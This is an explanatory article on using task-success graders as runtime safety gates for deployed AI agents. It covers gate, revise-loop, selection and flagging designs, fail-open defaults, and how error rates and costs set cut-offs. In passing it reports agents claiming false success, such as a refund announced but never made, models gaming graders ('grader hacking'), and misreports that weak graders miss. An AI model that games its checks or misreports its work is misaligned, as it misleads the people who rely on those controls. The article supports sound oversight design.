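# Using task-success graders as runtime safety controls for deployed AI agents

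## What a task-success grader is and what changes when it leaves the test bench

A task-success grader is a program or model that decides whether an AI agent has done its task correctly. Researchers built these graders to score agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and to supply rewards for training. Developers now also use them as safety controls in deployed systems, where a grader's verdict can block an agent's work, send it back for another attempt, or select it from several candidates. A grader that did well on a benchmark may still be a poor safety control, because most of the conditions that made grading easy on the benchmark are absent in deployment.

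An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools by software that passes the model's output to the tools and returns the results. The model uses each result to choose its next step, and this repeats until the model stops. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can edit files, book flights and move money.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. It distinguishes the transcript of an attempt, which records every message and tool call, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment (often a database) when the attempt ends. A grader might examine either, and the two can conflict. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that announced a $686 refund to the customer's card in its closing message, though the database had no record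 of one. Advani calls this false success.

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that handles 1,000 refund requests. The agent can look up orders, read the store's refund policy, prepare a payment and write to the customer. The store owes some customers a full refund, some a partial refund and some nothing, so the correct result is sometimes a polite refusal. The retailer puts a grader between the agent and the payment system as a gate. When the agent finishes a case, the grader returns pass or fail, and only a pass releases the money and the message.

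### Three kinds of grader

An executable check runs code. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built one for agents that serve simulated retail and airline customers. In one of their tasks a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the store allows only one of the two, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. The expected answer is a single change to the database (the return of the water bottle) plus two figures, 54.04 and 41.64, somewhere in the agent's messages. When the conversation ends, the code compares the final database with the expected one, searches the messages for the figures and multiplies the results:

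reward = r_action × r_output

Each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent earns 1 only if both checks succeed. The agent never sees the expected answer. Yao and colleagues add that a reward of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful episode, because an agent could break the store's policy by issuing the return without first getting the customer's confirmation.

A model judge is a language model instructed to grade. Anthropic's guide sketches a test for a refund agent in which the judge uses a short rubric to assess whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. Comparing databases can't determine whether a reply was empathetic. The test also includes executable checks that the refund record has the status "processed" and that the amount is at most 100. Agent evaluations typically combine different kinds of checks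 in this way.

Developers train a reward model, usually on human comparisons, to give an output a numerical score. For example, people choose the better of two replies to the same disappointed customer, and training on many such choices produces a model that gives higher scores to the kind of reply people prefer. It might give a new reply a score of 1.7, but that number means little on its own. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scale varies from one reward model to another, so benchmarks test whether the model gives the better of two answers the higher score. A gate needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose a cut-off.

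People can also grade, and developers calibrate model judges against human judgement, but human grading is slow and expensive. Choosing an automated grader means trading flexibility against reliability. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, describe model judges as flexible but inconsistent and too sensitive to surface plausibility. Executable checks are reliable and easy to inspect where they apply, but each covers little ground and takes effort to write. In the refund case, code can confirm an amount to the cent, but it can't determine whether a customer's story about a broken kettle entitles her to an exception.

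### Three uses of a verdict

The same verdict can serve for measuring, for training or for controlling.

Measuring comes down to averages. A researcher runs the agent on a set of tasks, counts the passes and reports the share.

Training uses a grader's scores to update the model. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a cycle in which the model produces attempts, graders score them, and an algorithm updates the model to increase its expected reward. The updated model then produces the next round of attempts. A developer can use the same grader for evaluation and training. *Graders*, the documentation for a service OpenAI is retiring, covers both evaluation and fine-tuning. The grader it describes compares the model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset and returns a number between 0 and 1. The documentation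 also warns developers about "grader hacking", in which a model in training finds weaknesses in the grader and scores well while human experts rate its work poorly.

A system that uses a grader as a control applies the verdict to one piece of work while somebody is waiting for it. The system can release the work, withhold it, ask the agent to revise it, or choose another candidate. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka intend the small programs their method generates for this use as well as for training. These programs can filter or rank a model's outputs, or guide a repair.

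When a grader is used to measure agents, an occasional wrong verdict does limited harm. If a researcher knows roughly how often the grader errs, the average can still rank two agents correctly. When the grader is used to control a deployed agent, each verdict determines the outcome of one customer's case, so averaging can't offset an error.

### What the grader loses in deployment

The biggest thing a grader loses in deployment is reference information, meaning the known answer, hidden tests or expected end state that an evaluation grader compares the agent's work against. The code in τ-bench can grade Mei Davis's case because a person worked out the correct end state beforehand. The retailer doesn't have the correct end state for each of its 1,000 refund requests, and it would hardly need the agent if it did.

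Yan and colleagues describe the difference as a change in the grading function's inputs. With a reference, the grader computes R(q, gt, r), where q is the request, gt the known correct answer and r the response, so it mostly compares two answers. Without a reference, it computes R(q, r) and has to work out, at least in part, what a correct answer would be.

They also measured how much accuracy judges lose without the reference answer. Their benchmark has 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, so random guessing would be right half the time. Twelve language models judged the responses with the reference answer in the prompt, and then without it. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate with a reference, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, which means its errors rose from about one verdict in 24 to about one in five. Most of the other judges lost between 5 and 18 percentage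 points. Reward models without references stayed below 80% even on the simpler task of picking the correct response from each pair.

These questions had short, definite answers, unlike a refund conversation. A reference seems to help less on open-ended work, perhaps partly because an example of good work is weaker evidence than a known right answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested eleven judges on five datasets. Its best method, which has the judge use a strong response as a reference, averaged 79.1% accuracy, against 72.3% for a baseline with no reference.

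A deployed grader still has the request, the policy, the transcript and the live database, which are enough for some useful checks. Code can confirm that a refund record exists, which would have exposed Advani's airline agent, and that the amount does not exceed what the customer paid. It cannot detect that a properly recorded refund went to someone who dropped the kettle and called it faulty. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on 20 case studies and surveys of 86 deployed systems, found that coding teams can verify work through compilation and test suites, while most agents operate without fast automated signals. Even in software, a project's existing tests may show only that a change didn't break existing behaviour. A benchmark also has tests for the new behaviour, but in ordinary work somebody still has to write them.

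### Vague requests and a different mix of work

Benchmark developers work hard to give each task one right answer. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction for each simulated customer, ran an agent on it, read the result, and reworded the instruction until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked every task that had a low success rate. Anthropic's general rule is that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on a good task.

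Customers follow no such rule. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real coding sessions with 1,229 benchmark problems. Of the real requests, 88% contained little or nothing beyond a problem statement, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. When the team cut 381 benchmark tasks down to this realistic form, seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer on average. A description of the desired behaviour helped most with bug fixes, and the reason for wanting the feature helped most with new features. Only 5% of real requests included that information.

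The experiment measured agents, and its graders had hidden tests throughout. A deployed grader would have to work from the same incomplete request as the agent. The desired behaviour is more or less the success criterion, so when the user leaves it out, the grader lacks the criterion it is supposed to check. For example, a customer who writes "this arrived broken, please sort it out" may want a refund or a new kettle. If the agent and the grader both assume she wants a refund, they will agree with each other and can both be wrong.

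Some of the missing criteria are never written down. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark based on production work, attributes part of the gap to constraints that insiders take for granted and outsiders cannot see. In its survey of 27 companies with AI products, about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria.

The mix of tasks in deployment also differs from the mix in benchmarks. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li et al., 2026) sorted 76,155 real sessions of OpenClaw, a widely used agent for developers, into task categories and compared the proportions with those in existing benchmarks. On a distance scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (nothing in common), SWE-bench, a standard set of coding tasks, scored 0.615 and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 scored 0.905. The categories were designed around OpenClaw, so the figures measure distance from what OpenClaw's users do and do not show that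 the benchmarks are unrealistic in general.

Of 6,995 sessions that had passed quality screening, about a quarter dropped out at the stage where each task needed an automatic scorer, and the team removed tasks that called for subjective or aesthetic judgement. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means that a grader's benchmark record comes from the gradable part of the work, while a deployed grader has to grade whatever arrives. A product recall or a new returns policy can also change the retailer's requests within a week, so an error rate from last month's cases may not carry over.

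### When a verdict has consequences

Graders make mistakes on benchmarks too, sometimes large ones. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. In those tasks the correct outcome is an unchanged database, for instance because the customer's ticket is non-refundable. Graders can also reject correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". It scored 95% after repairs to the grading and the tasks, and with a less restrictive setup for the agent.

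Both cases distorted a score, which researchers can correct by fixing the grader, running the tasks again and publishing the new result. The retailer cannot undo a refund it has already paid by rerunning the task. If its grader passes wrong work (a false accept), the mistake reaches a customer. If it fails correct work (a false reject), a customer waits for money the store owes her, or an employee has to step in. How many of the 1,000 requests end each way depends on both the agent's accuracy and the grader's error rates.

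The relative importance of the two errors also changes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI built an automatic code reviewer. In training, according to the paper, an over-sensitive check is acceptable, and the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible. For the reviewer that people use every day, the developers accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that users bypass a noisy tool. That choice is reasonable for a reviewer that advises programmers, but harder to defend for a gate with no human review after it. Trębacz and colleagues name over-reliance on a clean review as a serious risk.

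A false accept may also go unnoticed for a long time. On a benchmark, a researcher can compare the verdict with the reference, but in deployment the error comes to light only through its consequences, if at all. For example, the insurance agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* receive feedback only as financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Partly for this reason, people still do much of the checking. Of 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluate deployed agents, 74% relied on human review, 52% used model judges and 42% used rules, and many combined these methods.

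The last difference is that a deployed grader's verdict changes what happens next. A benchmark grader scores finished work without changing it. If the retailer sends each failed refund back to the agent, the agent tries again until an attempt passes. Customers then receive only the results that the grader passed, including any errors it missed. If the retailer also trains the agent on the verdicts, the agent becomes more likely to produce whatever the grader passes.

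This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, said that a regularity in observed data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Manheim and Garrabrant apply the idea to any system that people improve using a metric, where past some point further optimization achieves nothing or does harm. For the retailer, the regularity is that refunds which pass the grader are usually correct, and every retry and every round of training on the grader's verdicts puts pressure on that regularity.

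## How graders are built into deployed agents

Developers build graders into agents in four main ways. A gate allows an action or releases work only if the grader passes it. A revise loop sends failed work back to the agent for another attempt. In best-of-n selection, the agent produces several candidates and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Flagging attaches the grader's findings to the work and leaves the decision to a person.

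Each arrangement needs a rule for when the grader gives no verdict because a model call timed out or a script crashed. A system fails open if it lets the work through in that case, and fails closed if it holds the work back. Suppose the retailer's grader times out on 20 of the 1,000 refund requests. Those refunds go out unchecked if the gate fails open, while the customers wait for an employee to look at their cases if it fails closed.

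### Gates

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers build gates out of hooks, which are scripts or prompts that run automatically at set points in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example of a gate on shell commands. Before Claude runs a command that deletes files, Claude Code sends the hook the tool's name and the full command. The script searches the command for "rm -rf", which deletes whole folders without asking, and returns "deny" if it finds it. Claude Code then blocks the command and shows Claude the reason. If the script returns nothing, the command must still pass the normal permission process.

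Like OpenAI's Auto-review, this hook checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether a task is done. Developers can use the same method to attach a task-success grader that runs when Claude finishes responding or marks a task as completed. But a hook can block a tool call only if it runs before the call; after that, it can only give feedback on it. If the retailer's agent can pay customers directly while it works, a grader that runs at the end of the case is too late to prevent a wrong payment.

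Several of these systems fail open by default. Anthropic specified in its 2025 hooks documentation that a script blocks an action only if it exits with code 2. Execution continues after any other error code, so an ordinary crash in the script doesn't block the action. OpenAI's Guardrails library, which runs checks on a model's inputs and outputs, similarly reports that a check found no problem if the check can't run. OpenAI calls this default mode "fail-safe", although engineers would usually call it failing open. Developers can switch to a "fail-secure" mode that raises an error instead.

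Qodex, a small vendor of automatic code review, sells a product that checks pull requests, which are code changes proposed for a project. Customers can let it block merges. A fault in Qodex's own infrastructure does not block the merge, but a review that runs out of budget counts as a failure. Findings that the product could not confirm never block a merge, because Qodex believes that blocking on them "would destroy trust faster than missing a bug".

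Evaluation tools can be stricter about grading failures. The grader in *Rubric Graders*, part of Letta's documentation for its agent-testing software, returns a score of 0 whenever grading fails. On a benchmark the agent only loses a point, but in a product the same rule would stop a customer's work every time the grading model went down. This is probably why vendors prefer to fail open.

### A revise loop from start to finish

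Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a revision loop in Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for developers. The developer supplies a task description, a rubric and, optionally, a limit on iterations (3 by default, 20 at most). When the agent finishes a draft, the platform starts a grader in a separate context window so that the agent's choices don't influence it. The grader scores each criterion separately and explains what passed and what failed, and the agent uses this feedback in its next attempt.

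In *Outcomes*, a tutorial for the feature, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) asked an agent for a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars in the United States and allowed five iterations. The task listed seven topics in a few words each, but the rubric was much more specific. For example, where the task listed "named-operator economics", the rubric required a charging company's net profit or loss from its most recent annual or quarterly report, with a citation to the filing on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) website. The grader also had to open every cited page, search it for the quoted words and decide whether they supported the claim. It used the same model and tools as the agent that wrote the brief.

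The first draft covered five of the seven topics properly. It gave no figure for demand charges, which are utilities' fees for peak power use, and it cited a news site for the losses of the charging company EVgo. The writer added a figure of $20 per kilowatt and cited a press release that EVgo had filed with the SEC. A fresh grader rejected the press release because it was not an annual or quarterly report. The writer then cited the annual report, and the third grader passed the brief. The run took 12 minutes and 56 seconds.

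Nowicki and Bhat present this as a success, and the brief did improve, but the final verdict looks wrong for two reasons. First, the brief gave EVgo's loss for 2024, although the run took place in May 2026. American listed companies publish results every quarter, so a more recent report should have been available. After two rounds of strict grading on the type of document, the last grader passed one of the right type from the wrong year. Second, the rubric required each quotation to support its claim, but the quotation for EVgo's loss was a table heading that didn't give the figure.

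Nowicki and Bhat warn that by default a grader approves everything. If the rubric says only to check that the brief covers demand charges, a grader can pass the brief after finding a paragraph on the subject, without opening a source. They advise developers to require evidence for each criterion and to rule out the writer's likely shortcuts, such as replacing a dead link with a copy of the page from another site. They note that a lenient grader ends the loop by accepting a bad version, whereas being too strict adds an extra iteration.

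Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Outcomes raised the task success rate by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. On internal benchmarks for producing files, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. The announcement doesn't give baseline rates or the number of tasks. The figures describe the average quality of the work, so they don't show how often the grader passes a bad draft.

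### What happens after a failed verdict

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers a similar loop called RubricMiddleware. LangChain's *Grading rubrics* describes it as a runtime version of a method that developers already use for evaluation, in which a model judge scores outputs in batches. The grader reviews the transcript against the rubric, and failed criteria go back to the agent with comments. The default limit is again three iterations. The two products give nearly the same list of results:

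| Situation | Outcomes | RubricMiddleware |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion passes | "satisfied"; the session goes idle | "satisfied"; the run ends |
| A criterion fails and attempts remain | "needs_revision"; the agent tries again | "needs_revision"; the agent tries again |
| A criterion fails on the last attempt | "max_iterations_reached"; the agent takes one closing turn, then the session goes idle | "max_iterations_reached"; the caller gets the last output |
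| The rubric doesn't fit the work | "failed"; the session goes idle | "failed"; the caller gets the last output |
| The grader crashes or times out | No result listed | "grader_error"; the caller gets the last output |
| Somebody interrupts the run | "interrupted"; the developer can set a new outcome | The run stops; if the developer saved its state, the next call resumes grading |

Neither product withholds work that failed. In Outcomes, the agent writes its files to an output folder, and they become available for download shortly after it finishes writing them, according to Anthropic's *Adding files*. Anthropic's instructions don't make downloading depend on the grader's verdict, so a developer can download a rejected draft as easily as an approved one. The session's status doesn't distinguish them either, since the session goes idle after a pass, after a failure and after the last attempt.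 Anthropic's *Session operations* cautions that an idle session may still have work under way. To block failed work, the developer's own program has to read the result and hold back anything that isn't "satisfied".

LangChain warns that when its *RubricMiddleware* ends grading without a pass, the last message is whatever the agent produced just before grading stopped, and that callers must check a separate status field. This check is easy to forget, and LangChain's own worked example prints the last message without it. Developers also can't block the work through the function LangChain provides for monitoring verdicts, because the software logs any error the function raises and continues. For its own coding agent, LangChain added a version of the middleware that retries the grader's model calls after temporary faults, which should make missing verdicts rarer.

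The same worked example shows how a grader can make an agent's work worse. The user asks for a function that lists the repeated elements of a list "in the order they first appear". One of the four tests the grader can run uses the input 1, 2, 2, 3, 1. The number 1 appears first, so on the natural reading the answer is 1, 2, but the test passes only if the function returns 2, 1. A correct function would therefore fail, and the loop would make the agent revise it until the function no longer followed the user's instruction.

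Products differ in what they let the grader examine. The Outcomes grader can open files and web pages. The RubricMiddleware grader, often a smaller, cheaper model than the agent, has tools only if the developer supplies them, and otherwise judges from the transcript alone. Claude Code's goal command, which keeps the agent working until it meets a condition, uses a small model with no tools. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* therefore advises users to choose conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, such as a test run whose results appear in the conversation. If Claude misreports something that the conversation doesn't show, this grader can't check it.

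The goal command has no fixed limit on attempts. Users can add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns", but the small model judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached the limit. Claude Code does stop the loop if the agent goes several turns without using a tool, and returns control to the user with the goal still unmet. In the agent framework Mastra, a developer can require work to meet every criterion or loosen the rule to accept work that meets any one of them (Scanlon, 2026, *Introducing Rubric Scorers for Mastra Agents*).

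### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the grader scores several finished candidates, and the agent gets no comments. Suppose the retailer's agent drafts four replies to a customer and a reward model gives them 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7. The system sends the last one, even if all four promise a refund that the store doesn't owe, because it always sends the reply with the highest score. Selection alone therefore can't reject all the candidates. Drawing more candidates also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake.

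A developer can make the selector act as a gate as well by adding a minimum score. Spiral, a writing tool from the media company Every, does roughly this. According to Anthropic, several agents write drafts in parallel, and the Outcomes grader scores each draft against Every's editorial principles and the user's own style. Outcomes doesn't block drafts itself, but Every has added that step, so Spiral returns only the drafts that meet the minimum score.

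If a system requires a minimum score, the developer has to decide what happens when no candidate reaches it. The system can return nothing, ask for more drafts or lower the minimum. Anthropic's description of Spiral doesn't cover this case. If the grader crashes on only one candidate, the system can drop that candidate and choose among the rest. If the grader is down altogether, the system has no scores to compare, and it fails open if it returns the first draft ungraded.

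### Flagging for human review

Automatic code review is the clearest example of flagging. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can review pull requests, which are proposed code changes, on GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the reviewer reads the change and any guidelines the team has written, then comments on issues in its top two priority classes. It runs when somebody asks for it or, if the team chooses, on every new pull request. Programmers can then ask Codex to fix what it found. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code.

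In October 2025, the system handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Inside OpenAI, authors changed the code in response to 52.7% of the system's comments.

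These numbers show that people use the reviewer and often act on its comments, but not how many bugs it misses. The 64% of Codex's pull requests that drew no comment include both clean code and code whose faults the reviewer overlooked. A code change is also weak evidence that a comment was right, especially since authors often had Codex make the change. The gap between 46% and 53% could come from worse comments on Codex's code or from authors caring less about code they didn't write.

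OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer count of reviews. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, estimates that Codex wrote about 293,000 pull requests on GitHub in the week to November 8, 2026, but that figure does not measure how many it reviewed. Amplifying also found that only 3.5% of the merged ones had any GitHub review on record. The true share is probably higher, since people can read code without leaving a record. Still, the finding suggests that much of this code is merged with little formal review, and flagging problems only helps if somebody reads the flags.

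Anthropic's equivalent product sends several agents to look for different kinds of bug, then tries to confirm each finding before showing it to the programmer. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The second figure doesn't include wrong findings that engineers ignored without marking.

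Anthropic's code review product never blocks a merge. *Code Review* explains that the check always ends with a "neutral" status, whether it finds serious bugs, finds none, crashes or times out. After a crash or a timeout, the check's title reports the problem, but no findings appear and the review doesn't restart by itself. Larger changes take longer to review, so they probably account for most timeouts. The reviewer also finds issues in larger changes more often, in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines compared with 31% of those with fewer than 50.

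A team that wants a gate can have its own software read the number of serious findings and block the merge if there are any. That software also has to check that the review finished, because if it treats a missing count as zero, it will pass every change the reviewer failed to examine.

### Quality aid or safety layer

Most makers present these graders as a way to improve an agent's work. Anthropic introduces Outcomes as a way to "define the quality bar", and LangChain recommends its loop for tasks that a model can't reliably get right on the first try, such as writing a haiku with the correct number of syllables. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests* similarly offers Codex to teams that want another signal before a person approves a merge.

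Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI describe the same reviewer in stronger terms, calling it a "dependable safety layer" and placing it alongside other defences, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and actions. They train it separately from the checks that supply rewards and credit it with preventing several critical failures inside OpenAI. Yet they also call it a support tool that can't replace careful judgement. These descriptions can both be true if a programmer reads the reviewer's comments before merging, but the reviewer can't stop a team from merging without reading them.

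## What a grader's error rates mean for the work that gets through

How well a grader protects customers depends on the share of approved work that is wrong. A short formula gives this share from the grader's error rates and the agent's error rate.

### From error rates to released mistakes

A grader that returns pass or fail has two error rates. The false accept rate, f, is the share of wrong outputs it passes. The false reject rate, r, is the share of correct outputs it fails. If p is the share of outputs that are correct before grading, the base rate of wrong outputs is 1 − p.

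Precision and recall describe a grader as a detector of mistakes. Recall is the share of wrong outputs that it blocks, which equals 1 − f. Precision is the share of blocked outputs that are wrong, and it changes with the base rate.

Papers differ in which verdict they call "positive". In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that a grader accepts, which is f. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for tools that detect false citations, uses the same term for the share of genuine citations that a tool wrongly flags, which corresponds to r. Anyone who takes a "5% false-positive rate" from a paper has to check which error it measures.

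Suppose an agent produces N outputs. Of these, pN are correct, and the grader passes p(1 − r)N of them. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and the grader passes (1 − p)fN of those. Dividing the wrong outputs that pass by all the outputs that pass gives

share of accepted work that is wrong = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + p(1 − r))

Suppose the retailer's grader has f = r = 10% and the agent gets 200 of the 1,000 refund requests wrong. The grader passes 720 of the 800 correct outputs and 20 of the 200 wrong ones, so 2.7% of the 740 released decisions are wrong. If the agent gets only 20 requests wrong, the same grader blocks 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 correct outputs, so 84% of its 116 blocks are mistaken.

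| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Passed | Wrong among the passed | Blocked | Correct among the blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 50 (10%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| 200 | 740 | 20 (2.7%) | 260 | 80 (31%) |
| 20 | 884 | 2 (0.2%) | 116 | 98 (84%) |

The two error rates have different effects. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the grader passes 10% of the wrong outputs (f) and blocks 10% of the correct ones (r). Halving f to 5% cuts the share of released work that is wrong from 2.7% to 1.4%. Halving r instead only cuts that share to 2.6%, but 40 fewer customers have correct work blocked.

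Kim and colleagues' results show how far precision can fall when mistakes are rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the false citations in their main test set and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones. More than half of the citations in that set were false, so about 92% of Gemini's flags were right. If 2% of citations were false, which is more realistic, only about 16% of its flags would be right, the best precision of any independent tool they tested. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the false citations but wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones, so its precision at that rate would be about 11%.

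Kim and colleagues conclude that whether a conference can use a tool depends mostly on its rate of wrong flags, because a person has to check every flag. That makes sense for a conference with few reviewers. A retailer whose payments go out with no later check would probably prefer the tool that misses 9% of mistakes to the one that misses 52%.

### Scores and cut-offs

When a grader returns a score, raising the cut-off for a pass lowers f and raises r. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of correct outputs that pass against the share of wrong outputs that pass at every possible cut-off.

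AUROC, the area under this curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a grader that guesses and 1 for one that ranks every correct output above every wrong one.

A grader with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the cut-off a developer needs. Suppose a grader has an AUROC of 0.90 and its scores for correct and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. To hold f to 1%, the developer would have to set the cut-off so high that the grader rejected about 70% of correct work. AUROC also doesn't account for the base rate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) warns that ROC plots can mislead readers when one class is much rarer than the other, as mistakes are for a good agent.

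### How costs set the cut-off

Let q be the probability that an output is wrong, C_FA the cost of a false accept and C_FR the cost of a false reject. Passing the output has an expected cost of q × C_FA, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FR. Blocking therefore makes sense once

q ≥ C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to code patches. The cut-off is 50% if the two mistakes do equal harm, and 1/11, or 9.1%, if a false accept does ten times as much harm as a false reject.

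With human checks, the retailer needs two cut-offs instead of one. Suppose a wrong payment costs it $100, refusing a correct refund costs $10, and an employee can settle any case correctly for $2. The retailer should release a refund without a check only if q, the probability that the refund is wrong, is below 2%, because above that the expected loss exceeds the cost of a check. It should refuse one without a check only if q is above 80%. An employee should check the cases in between. If a check cost more than about $9, it would never be worthwhile, and the single cut-off of 9.1% would apply.

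A gate can be useful even when most of its blocks are mistaken, if checks are cheap. In the case with 20 wrong outputs, releasing everything costs the retailer $2,000 in wrong payments, and having an employee check all 1,000 requests also costs $2,000. If employees check only the 116 blocked requests, the checks cost $232 and the two wrong payments that get through cost $200, for a total of $432. With the worse agent, which produces 200 wrong outputs, using the gate costs $2,520 because 20 wrong payments get through, so at these prices it is cheaper to check every request for $2,000.

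Trębacz and colleagues use similar reasoning to decide which findings OpenAI's code reviewer should show to programmers. They want findings that maximize

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the bug the reviewer reports is real. C_saved is the cost that the comment avoids, C_human verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the additional cost of a wrong comment. Suppose a bug would cost $100, checking a comment costs $5, and a false alarm costs another $15. The comment is worth posting if P(correct) is above about 17%. A comment on a typo in somebody's private research notebook may not be worth posting even if it is certainly right, because reading it costs more than it saves.

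The formula assigns silence a value of zero, so the harm from a missed bug enters only through C_saved, which depends on what happens after the review. If tests and colleagues would catch the bug anyway, C_saved is small. If the team merges whatever the reviewer doesn't flag, C_saved is the full harm the bug would do in production, and the reviewer should comment even when the evidence is much weaker.

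### A test of cost-based gates on code patches

A cut-off of 9.1% is useful only if the grader can identify work with a lower risk than that. Kudum and colleagues tested this on 360 issues from Python projects. For each issue, they had one patch that passed an archived set of tests and one that failed them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 reviewed the patches. The models saw the issue, the patch and the surrounding code, but could not run anything.

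In the team's modular design, the reviewer estimated the probability of failure without seeing the costs. A program calibrated the estimate against known outcomes, combined it with a score from a second model, and applied the cut-off. Other variants used only the reviewer's estimate, only the second model's score, or a simple warning in place of that score.

When accepting a failing patch counted as much as rejecting a working one, the combined version accepted between 58% and 68% of the 400 test patches and did better than rejecting everything. When accepting a failing patch counted ten times as much, every variant rejected every patch, because no patch had a calibrated risk of failure below 9.1%, the threshold for acceptance at that weighting.

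Putting the costs in the reviewer's prompt gave worse results. At 10 to 1, the models' decisions cost between 1.4 and 3.7 times as much as rejecting everything, because they accepted too many bad patches. The models' probability estimates for the same patch and evidence also shifted by an average of 14 to 17 percentage points when the prompt changed from equal costs to 10 to 1, although costs don't affect whether a patch works. In 37 of 80 cases where the prompt contained a reassuring signal, Mistral's model gave the cut-off printed in the prompt as its estimate. Developers can avoid this problem by asking for the probability first and applying the costs in code.

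The total rejection at 10 to 1 is partly due to the test set, which was built so that half the patches failed. To accept a patch, a reviewer needed evidence strong enough to lower the odds of failure from even to below 1 to 10. If only 10% of patches failed, the average patch would already be close to the cut-off, and mildly reassuring evidence would be enough to accept it. Reviewers that can run code might also produce better estimates. Still, these scores were too weak to support a strict gate when the agent was wrong half the time.

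### Estimating the false accept rate

Developers can measure f only by running the grader on outputs they know to be wrong and counting how many it passes.

A grader that passes none of 300 wrong outputs may still have a false accept rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of passing none of them would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the test rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, if a grader passes none of n wrong outputs, the upper limit on its false accept rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore requires testing about 3,000 wrong outputs and passing none. If the grader passes three of 300, the estimated rate is 1% and the upper limit is about 2.6%.

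Failures are hard to collect when the agent rarely fails. If 2% of refund decisions are wrong, the retailer has to check about 15,000 random cases to find 300 wrong ones. It could plant errors instead, but those may be easier for the grader to catch than the agent's own mistakes. Reviewing only the blocked cases, as many companies naturally would, gives no information about f, because every false accept is among the cases that passed.

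Auditing passed work avoids some of these problems because the retailer doesn't need to know f, r or p. If employees check 300 randomly chosen refunds that the grader passed and find no mistakes, the retailer can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of its released work is wrong.

If the retailer does know f and r, it can also estimate how often its agent is wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, starts from the fact that the pass rate includes both correct and wrong work. In the notation used here, the pass rate is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f, which rearranges to

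p = (pass rate − f) / (1 − f − r)

A pass rate of 74% with f = r = 10% gives 0.64 / 0.80, or 80% correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for benchmark scores. The correction becomes unreliable when the denominator is small, because small errors in f and r cause large errors in p.

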